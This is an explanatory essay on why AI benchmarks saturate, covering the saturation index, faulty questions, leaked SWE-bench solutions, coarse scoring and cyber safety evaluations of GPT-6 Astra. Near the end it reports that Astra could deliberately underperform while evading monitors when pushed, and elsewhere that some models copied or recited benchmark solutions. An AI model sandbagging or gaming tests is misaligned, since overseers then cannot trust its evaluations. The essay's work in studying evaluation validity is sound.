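$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07 + 0.90 \times 0.10}{100}} \approx 0.039 , \qquad R \approx \frac{0.03}{0.039} \approx 0.76 , \qquad S \approx e^{-0.58} \approx 0.56 .$$

With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error is a tenth as large, $R$ is 7.6 and $S$ is $e^{-58}$, which is effectively zero. So the same two scores can make the benchmark either fairly saturated or not saturated at all, depending on how many questions are used in the formula, and the data don't determine that number.

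The study sorts values of $S$ into five labels. Working backwards from each boundary gives the gap in standard errors that it stands for:

| Label | $S$ | $R$, the gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Very high saturation | 0.9 or more | 0.32 or less |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | Below 0.01 | More than 2.15 |

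Statisticians usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors before they call a difference real, and Akhtar and colleagues use the same threshold for calling top models alike. A gap of exactly that size gives $S = e^{-3.84} \approx 0.02$ and the label "low". By the study's own threshold, the top models are therefore alike on almost every benchmark with "low" saturation and every one with "moderate", including Humanity's Last Exam. Its five best models in the study were spread over 11.4 points, but $R$ was only 1.23. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless write that it "retains strong discriminative power".

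It probably does, and the problem is the effective test size. The study gives full results for five benchmarks, which make it easy to calculate what $R$ would be with the ordinary formula.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | $S$ | $R$ | $R$ with the full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
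| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 8.7 |

None of the five benchmarks can distinguish its first-ranked model from its fifth using the study's formula, but all except LiveBench and MATH-500 can using the ordinary formula.

The larger error has some justification, because leaderboards often mix results from different companies, prompts and settings, and the noise this adds doesn't shrink when a test has more questions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so by the ordinary formula the gap of less than a point between its first and third models is statistically significant. Yet few people would choose a model because of that gap, and a change of prompt might reverse it. But taking the square root of the test size doesn't estimate this noise. It only increases the error by a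 factor that grows with the length of the test. The right error may even be smaller than the ordinary one, because all the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones, so some of the luck affects both scores and cancels out in the gap. Running the same models several times under the same conditions would show how much the scores vary, and so which formula is more accurate.

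In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and colleagues test their saturation index by comparing the standard version with versions that use the full test size, ignore test size, or look at the top three models instead of five. The order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, but most labels changed. Only 18% of benchmarks kept their label with the full test size, 23% when test size was ignored and 48% with three models. Most of those that changed moved by one label. The index therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation reasonably well but is a poor way to count how many are saturated.

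### No term for the ceiling

The definition of saturation has two conditions, but the formula covers only the first and does not measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at that ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 30%.

The index can rate a benchmark as more saturated when models score lower on it. In the example of 93% and 90% on 10,000 questions, $S$ was 0.56. If both scores were 50 points lower, at 43% and 40%, $S$ would rise to 0.83 and the label would change from "moderate" to "high", although the models would fail most of the test. This happens because chance affects scores near 50% the most, so the same three-point gap is weaker evidence of a real difference between the models.

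This problem occurs in practice with LiveBench, which has the highest $S$ of the five benchmarks in the table but a top score of about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, and they warn more generally that a high $S$ doesn't mean models have solved the task. Still, the nearly half of benchmarks they report as "saturated" in their headline finding include stagnated ones, and the study doesn't give separate counts.

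In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) used the index to look for ceilings in different kinds of task. The maths benchmarks with high saturation all had top scores near 100%. Of the writing benchmarks, all but one showed high saturation, and most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that a maths problem contains everything needed to determine the answer, while a request for a story doesn't. What counts as a good story depends partly on the reader, so no model could get full marks, however capable.

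The index can't show whether that is right. Scores that cluster at 70% could have hit a permanent ceiling, or they could have stalled temporarily, as ARC-AGI scores did before reasoning models arrived. They could also come from a leaderboard that nobody has updated with newer models, which Akhtar and colleagues say is a common problem.

### What goes with saturation

For their main analysis, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports mentioned 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size and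 who wrote the questions.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an $S$ of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. These numbers describe the models of 2025. In the study, Grok 4 scored highest on GPQA Diamond with 87.7%, and the fifth model scored 82.9%. By September 2026, the top five models in OpenAI's table scored between 93.7% and 96.0%. Because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, those scores give an $S$ of about 0.93. The choice of formula matters little here, because even with the full test size the gap between the first and fifth models is only about one standard error. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May.

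Older benchmarks were saturated more often than younger ones, but the trend is not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over 60 months old. The average $S$ was 0.51 in the younger group and 0.60 in the older one. Judging by the study's other figures on age, 54.5% must be 12 benchmarks out of 22. At the younger group's rate, nine or ten of the 22 would have been saturated, so the difference amounts to two or three benchmarks.

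Age should have some effect on saturation, since models improve and the questions stay the same. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that older benchmarks saturate because developers keep tuning their models against the same fixed tests. If so, a popular benchmark should saturate faster than an obscure one of the same age. Saturation had a weak positive correlation with citations that was not significant ($\rho = 0.22$, $p = 0.12$), and almost no correlation with how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports ($\rho = 0.05$). Older tests may simply be easier, because they were written to challenge weaker models.

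Larger tests had lower saturation, even after adjusting for other properties. But part of this result follows from the formula. If two models get 93% and 90%, the saturation score $S$ is 0.94 on a test of 100 questions and 0.56 on a test of 10,000, even if the questions are equally hard and the models are the same. Larger tests can detect smaller differences between models, which is useful, but the finding doesn't show that they stay difficult for longer.

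Akhtar and colleagues also fitted one statistical model that included all the properties. Age and size had the most consistent effects, and the model accounted for 88% of the variation in $S$. With this many properties and only 60 benchmarks, however, a close fit is easy to get and may not hold for new benchmarks. The effect of size is also partly built in, because size is used to calculate $S$.

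*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although many people expect a benchmark to last longer if its questions are secret, because developers can't train on them. Akhtar and Reuel's slides list private test sets under "Myth Busting". This label goes much too far, because the current version of the study includes only four private benchmarks. An earlier version counted eight and reached the same conclusion.

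Four private benchmarks are too few to show much about whether secrecy prevents saturation. Slightly over half of the 60 benchmarks were not saturated, so if secrecy made no difference, the chance that all four private ones would escape saturation is about $0.52^4$, or 7%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result would not have counted as significant even if secrecy had protected every one of them. The study therefore gives no reason to believe that private questions don't help. Their benefit is limited, though, because secrecy prevents cheating and memorising, but a model that has really become better at the task will get a high score anyway.

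The 28 multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than the 31 with free-form answers. This is one of the study's better comparisons because the two groups are similar in size and age. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues don't think language caused the difference.

### Do experts write longer-lasting benchmarks?

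According to the study's summary, benchmarks created by experts resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, whose questions come from large numbers of online workers. If true, this would be useful to know because experts are expensive to hire.

The sample had 24 expert benchmarks and 18 crowdsourced ones. The crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also significantly older ($p = 0.0017$). Researchers crowdsourced most datasets before language models became good, and turned to experts when the crowdsourced questions had become too easy, so the method, age and difficulty of benchmarks all changed together. Akhtar and colleagues write that expert benchmarks were less saturated "at comparable ages", but they give no test of that comparison, and curation isn't among the properties they single out in the combined model. Later in the paper they say only that expert design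 "may" help and that age remains a confounding factor, which describes the evidence more fairly.

The individual cases give the claim little support. MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond are both expert benchmarks in the study's own records, and both are saturated. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert benchmarks that have lasted. But five models now score between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. Those scores would give an $S$ above 0.7 on any test of up to 10,000 puzzles, and this version has far fewer. On the second version, released in 2025, the five best models in OpenAI's table already scored between 89.2% and 95.0%. ARC-AGI did last for years, but one benchmark isn't enough to show whether that was because experts designed it or because its puzzles happened to need something that language models only acquired recently.

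If difficulty is the real cause, hiring experts helps only as long as they can write questions that models fail. Epoch AI, a research group that runs FrontierMath, thinks this period is ending for classic benchmarks, which have text-only questions, easily graded answers, and problems that human experts can solve within hours. It suggests giving up one of these features. For example, its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA furniture kit and asked models to find the manual step that first used each part. Top models scored around 40%.

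### Replacing saturated benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers refresh their questions regularly, write more of them, publish margins of error, and decide in advance when to retire the test. The advice about refreshing is plausible, but their data give it little support. LiveBench, which replaces its questions regularly, had one of the highest saturation values in the study, and LiveCodeBench, which also adds new problems, had 0.77. New questions of the same difficulty stop models from scoring well by memorising old ones, but models that have mastered that kind of question will answer the new ones well too.

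Replacing a benchmark's questions has a larger effect when the old ones may have leaked into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, which leaves room to measure improvement beyond Astra. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorised.

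Regulators have a harder time replacing benchmarks than researchers do. Akhtar and Reuel warn that a fixed list of benchmarks in a law or a standard can go out of date faster than anyone can amend it. A regulator would then rely on a test that every leading model passes.

Another option is to build benchmarks without a top score. Epoch AI points to tasks such as speeding up a numerical program, which have no natural endpoint, and to its own collection of mathematical problems that were unsolved when it chose them. But a set of unsolved problems gives few results to average, so Epoch AI expects to treat each solution as a case study instead of reporting a percentage.

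## What a near-perfect benchmark score shows

GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. The simplest explanation is that the model has mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can mean this if the benchmark is valid. But a model can also score well because its training data included the answers, because its developer tuned it to the test's format, or because the scoring accepts wrong answers. The best models can stop improving below 100% because the remaining questions are faulty, or tie because the scoring can't distinguish a better answer from a worse one. The score alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply, so researchers need further tests.

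| Explanation | Test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model has mastered the task | New questions of the same kind and difficulty | The score hardly changes |
| The remaining questions are faulty | Experts re-check the questions that the best models miss | Many have a wrong or ambiguous answer |
| The answers leaked into training | New questions, and prompts that ask the model to recite the old ones | The score drops, or the model recites answers |
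| The developer tuned the model to the format | The same problems in another format | The score drops although the content is the same |
| The scoring is too coarse | A finer grading of the same answers | Tied models separate |

Several explanations can be right at once. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, at least three were.

### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. More than 9% of these 5,700 questions were faulty. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others had two right answers or none. One econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that the benchmark doesn't include. Virology was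 the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100, including 33 with the wrong answer in the key.

Faulty questions limit how high even a perfect model can score. Let $e$ be the share of faulty questions and $g$ the chance that a model which knows the subject perfectly still matches the key on one of them. Then

$$\text{ceiling} = (1-e) + e\,g .$$

If the key is wrong, a perfect model never matches it, so $g = 0$ and MMLU's ceiling is 93.5%. If a perfect model must guess at random among four options, $g = 0.25$ and the ceiling is 95.1%. GPT-5.2's 92.4% is therefore only one to three points below the highest score a model could get through knowledge alone.

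The error rates of GPT-4 (13.6%) and GPT-5.2 (7.6%) both include errors on faulty questions, which no amount of knowledge would have prevented. If both models missed all the faulty questions, their error rates on the sound ones were 7.6% and 1.2%. If they matched the answer key on a quarter of the faulty questions, the rates were 9.3% and 2.9%. So errors on sound questions probably fell to between a third and a sixth of their earlier level, while the published scores seemed to flatten out.

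Gema and colleagues also report large changes in ranking when they count only sound questions. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to a four-way tie for first, though its original score of 57% was already close to the leader's 60%. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Dropping faulty questions can't explain that fall, because more than four-fifths of the questions would have to be faulty. The two scores probably come from runs that differed in some other way, such as the prompt.

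Error rates vary a lot between question sets. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) turned English question sets into Korean speech benchmarks after using language models to check the English answers. Desai and colleagues found a different kind of fault in bAbI, a test of simple reading comprehension. Its instructions require a one-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 questions is a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that follows the instructions can score at most 94.8%. Of the models they tested, 47 got all 52 questions wrong.

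| Question set | Questions checked | Share faulty | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 1,000 | 13.4% | Language models |
| MMLU | 5,700 | 6.5% (estimate for the whole set) | Human experts |
| LlamaQ | 300 | 6.3% | Language models |
| bAbI | 1,000 | 5.2% | Desai and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 2.8% | Language models |
| OpenBookQA | 455 | 0.2% | Language models |
| BIG-Bench Hard (a selection) | 1,000 | 0.1% | Language models |

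The language models corrected an answer only when two of them agreed, so they probably missed some faults. Web Questions did worst mainly because some of its answers go out of date and others are too vague.

Faulty questions matter most for the strongest models, because these models make few mistakes on sound questions. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), between 42% and 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate image-recognition models were on images that probably had the wrong label. On ImageNet-Hard, a difficult set, the best model's score rose from 42.5% to 53.0% when the researchers accepted either the original or the corrected label, a change that could not lower any score. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern in a language task, deciding which meaning of a word applies in a sentence. Leading language models gained ten points over successive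 rounds of correction, while older, specialised systems gained barely one point from the main round.

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for faults in the pattern of models' answers. Item response theory comes from the analysis of exams. It describes the chance that a model matches the key on a given question as

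$$P = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} .$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability $c$ and an extremely strong one with probability $d$. On a sound question, $d$ should be close to 1, however hard the question is. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0, and flag the question if the curve with $d = 0$ fits better.

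They applied this to 114 models' answers to about 20,000 questions from seven benchmarks, and flagged 874 of the questions. A language model, using the opinions of several strong models, judged that 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Both the flag and the check therefore rely on strong models disagreeing with the answer key, and a misconception that the strong models share would be mistaken for a labelling error.

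### Leaked answers and familiar formats

The most direct way to test for leaked answers is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 grade-school mathematics problems designed to match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models, notably in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time did about as well on both sets, so their high GSM8K scores mostly reflected real skill at this kind of problem.

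The comparison depends on the new questions being as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange for advanced tasks. For this reason, GPT-6 Astra's drop from 100% on ExploitBench to 39.0% on OpenAI's newer version is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the new version consists of 20 serious flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, but doesn't report matching their difficulty to that of the old ones.

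Questions with wrong answers in the key offer another test, because a model that reproduces those errors may have seen the key. Land and Bikel looked for this in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key on 78% of the mislabelled questions, while its peers agreed on 38%. Its developers had trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may have included benchmark questions. Or they may have tuned it to this type of benchmark without using the questions. Land and Bikel say that the models' answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

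Gema and colleagues saw a similar sign in MMLU. On law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which the team took as possible evidence of memorisation. The evidence is weaker for law than for logic, because many of the law questions are faulty in that they don't say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law will often match the answer key without having seen it.

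Format also affected scores in Land and Bikel's data. Most benchmarks for reward models test whether a model can pick the best of several answers. Reward models scored modestly above their own average on these benchmarks and modestly below it on multiple-choice mathematics. Someone who tested a reward model only in the format it was built for would overestimate how well it can judge facts.

### SWE-bench Verified

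The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each problem is a bug report or change request that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already dealt with. The model receives the report or request, along with the code from before the developers' fix, and has to write its own fix. Two sets of hidden tests check it. According to OpenAI, one set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is solved, while the other passes both before and after, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. A model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

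Many of these problems were unfair because their descriptions were too vague or their tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. Developers widely adopted it as a measure of progress in programming.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

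In 49 problems the tests were too narrow and required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that left it out or gave it another name would fail. In another 26 problems the tests were too wide and checked for things the model had not been asked to do. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three, because the developers had fixed all three at once. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

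If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests are at least possible to pass.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. One of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that introduced this setting. It had evidently learned this in training, since the project's code and release notes are public.

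OpenAI then tested more broadly for leaked solutions by using GPT-5 to probe three models for up to 15 turns per problem: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the solutions and could vary its approach, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and fix from its identification number alone.

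This shows that solutions had leaked, but not how much the leak raised each score. OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. A model that recites a fix when pressed might also have been able to solve the problem without it. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, because they had information that the descriptions left out. So the leaked solutions probably helped most on the faulty problems, where even a good programmer would have to guess what the tests required. As models ran out of fair problems to solve, memory could account for more of each further gain.

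OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious problems. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken.

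A model couldn't score 80.3% if 30% of the problems were impossible to solve, and part of the explanation is that some broken problems are too easy to pass. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems. But even a model that passed all of those and every sound problem would score only about 75%, so the best model must have passed some of the problems that the engineers considered unfair, either by guessing what the tests required or by finding the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

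### Pass-or-fail scoring

Even with perfect tests and no leaks, SWE-bench Verified would record only whether a solution passed. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that much of the saturation in such benchmarks comes from this pass-or-fail scoring, not from the tasks. They rescored published results from eight benchmarks for agents, which are models with software that lets them run commands and edit files.

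In September 2026 the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified scored within 3.6 points of one another, and no two differed significantly. Together they had solved 91% of the problems, far more than any one of them had alone, so each had still failed some problems that another had solved.

The tests' errors were larger than the gaps between the agents. Another team's stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's original passes, which would take about 14 points off a score of 78%. So the benchmark rejects some correct solutions, as OpenAI found, and also accepts many wrong ones. The stricter tests reversed 8 of the 18 differences between neighbouring agents in the top 30. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours on the leaderboard is mostly noise.

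Pass-or-fail scoring also gives no credit for doing better than the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests where the aim is to find the best possible solution, and its official score separates the top ten models into three groups. Dong and colleagues rescored the same results, counting a pass whenever a model beat the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the new score no longer separated the top ten.

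They propose a graded score instead. Let $J$ be the quantity that matters, such as a contest score. $J_{\text{base}}$ is its value for a weak baseline, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is its value for a good human solution. $G$ is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't.

$$s = G \cdot \min\!\left(3,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\log (J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log (J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

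If the baseline gets 100 points and the human solution 200, a model with 200 points scores 1, one with 400 scores 2 and one with 800 scores 3. The scale is logarithmic, so each doubling raises the score by the same amount. The limit of 3 keeps one very high result from dominating the average.

The usual response to a saturated benchmark is to make it harder. Dong and colleagues raised the pass mark on the same contests by requiring models to beat the contest winner. This split the newest top ten into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on everything, so the stricter mark could not rank them against each other. The graded score could rank both old and new models.

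Its advantage was much smaller on the other benchmarks. The table shows how many groups of distinguishable models each method finds at the top.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups with pass-or-fail scoring | Groups with graded scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

Graded scoring was clearly better than pass-or-fail scoring on ALE-Bench, slightly better on AlgoTune and slightly worse on MLE-bench, where pass-or-fail scoring already separated the models well. The general claim about agent benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the ALE-Bench result.

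Dong and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. Some of its tests measure a quantity, such as a program's speed, compare it with a threshold and then discard it. The team kept the measurements for 13 such tasks and ran four models three times on each. Pass-or-fail scoring couldn't distinguish Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one task, all their runs passed, but Claude's typical solution made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two models' typical solutions made it 1.3 times faster. On another, the models' typical errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 37-fold difference.

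These differences on single tasks didn't produce a clear overall ranking. Graded scoring separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass-or-fail scoring separated three. With only three runs per task, the extra separation is doubtful. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks measure a quantity. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 problems from SWE-bench Verified, so graded scoring wouldn't work there unless someone rewrote the tasks.

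Grading more finely can also change what a benchmark measures. A programmer may not care whether a program runs twice as fast or ten times as fast, as long as it is fast enough. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, reports both a pass rate and a graded score. A solution passes only if it meets several requirements at once, so one with a very high score can still fail.

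In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use language models as judges for tasks with no quantity to measure. They took eight models with close scores on each of four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, and had a judge compare their answers in a knockout tournament. The resulting rankings correlated between 0.83 and 1.00 with those from comparing every pair of answers. A language model judged those comparisons too, so the correlations show that the tournament produces roughly the same rankings with fewer comparisons, but not that the rankings are right. If two models both choose the correct option on an MMLU question, the judge can only prefer one for its explanation, and MMLU wasn't designed to test explanations.

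### A lower bound but no upper bound

A perfect benchmark score shows that a model can do at least what the questions require, but it doesn't show whether the model would fail on slightly harder questions or only on much harder ones. In the same way, a working bathroom scale that goes up to 150 kg shows 150 for anyone who weighs that much or more, so that reading is only a lower bound on the person's weight.

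The lower bound that a score sets on a model's ability is only as reliable as the test. If the model memorized the answers, or the grading accepted incomplete solutions, the model may have less ability than the questions seem to require. For these reasons, a high SWE-bench Verified score is weak evidence even of the skill the benchmark was built to measure.

A low score isn't a firm upper bound on ability either. The model may have lacked a tool or enough time, or it may have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. But anyone who uses a low score to show that a model can't do something also has to show that the model was trying to do it.

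### When models pass the safety tests

Developers often use benchmarks to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They choose a task $T$ that any model with the dangerous ability $D$ should be able to do:

$$D \rightarrow T , \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg T \rightarrow \neg D .$$

A model that tries and fails at $T$ lacks the dangerous capability $D$, but a model that succeeds may or may not have it. A saturated safety test therefore shows neither that the model is safe nor that it is dangerous.

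GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench couldn't show whether the model had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's early results were too strong to rule out that level. Because ExploitBench uses known flaws, OpenAI had experts test Astra directly on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

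Tests with several levels of difficulty stay useful for longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so a future model still has room to do better. The difficulty labels may not be very accurate, since Astra's success rate was lower on medium challenges (30%) than on hard ones.

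The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has gone through two generations of tests within a year. It builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute also counted how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completed. Mythos averaged 22 and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway, because it never completed the attack.

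The AI Security Institute then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

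Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve successes in 12 attempts don't prove that a model will always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of such a streak ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$), so the usual 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 78% under the conditions of the test.

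The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result doesn't describe what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model might have succeeded less often without the error, so the error weakens the lower bound. Zero Energy can no longer serve as evidence that these models can't break into a network of this kind, but because nobody was defending the network, the result doesn't show how they would do against people trying to stop them.

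Both models always succeeded, so the pass rate can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this than GPT-6 Astra, but time and cost still could. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and a later model might do the same in an hour.

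## How a claim is argued from a benchmark score

A score doesn't show why a model did well, so anyone who draws a conclusion from it is also making assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure from educational testing for finding those assumptions and checking them. It has four steps:

1. State exactly what you want to conclude.
2. List the conditions under which the score would support that conclusion.
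3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again if necessary.

A broad conclusion usually combines several smaller inferences. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five common ones, and the conditions that would justify each.

| Inference | What someone concludes | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on new questions of the same kind | The questions played no part in building the model, they are an independent random sample, and there are enough of them |
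| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other benchmarks for the same task | Performance stays stable when the questions change, and a score on one metric is informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | It would do as well on the task itself | The benchmark's problem matches the task, its data cover the task's whole range, and its metric reflects doing the task well |
| Predictability | No model could do better | Researchers tried varied enough models with enough data, and the data include the relevant information |
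| Decision | Someone should act on the score | The rule for acting on it reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects |

In addition to the first three, a claim that a model has a broad ability, such as reasoning, needs a theory of what that ability is and how it relates to other abilities. It also needs test questions that represent the behaviour the theory connects with that ability.

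The argument is only as strong as its weakest condition, so that is the one to check first. For example, adding questions to SWE-bench Verified would make its scores more precise, but it wouldn't correct for the leaked solutions.

The predictability inference matters when every model does badly. In a 2017 contest, 160 teams tried to predict how American 15-year-olds were doing from 15 years of survey data about their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The low scores may be partly due to the data, which covered only 4,242 families, very few for the 12,942 variables recorded on each. Interviews with some of the families later turned up important facts that the survey had missed, such as one child's support from people outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka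 therefore conclude only that predictions from the kind of data usually available will probably be poor, not that people's lives are impossible to predict.

### ImageNet as a measure of progress

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is the claim that better results on ImageNet meant progress in image classification generally. A model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The ImageNet competition allowed five guesses per photograph, and the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

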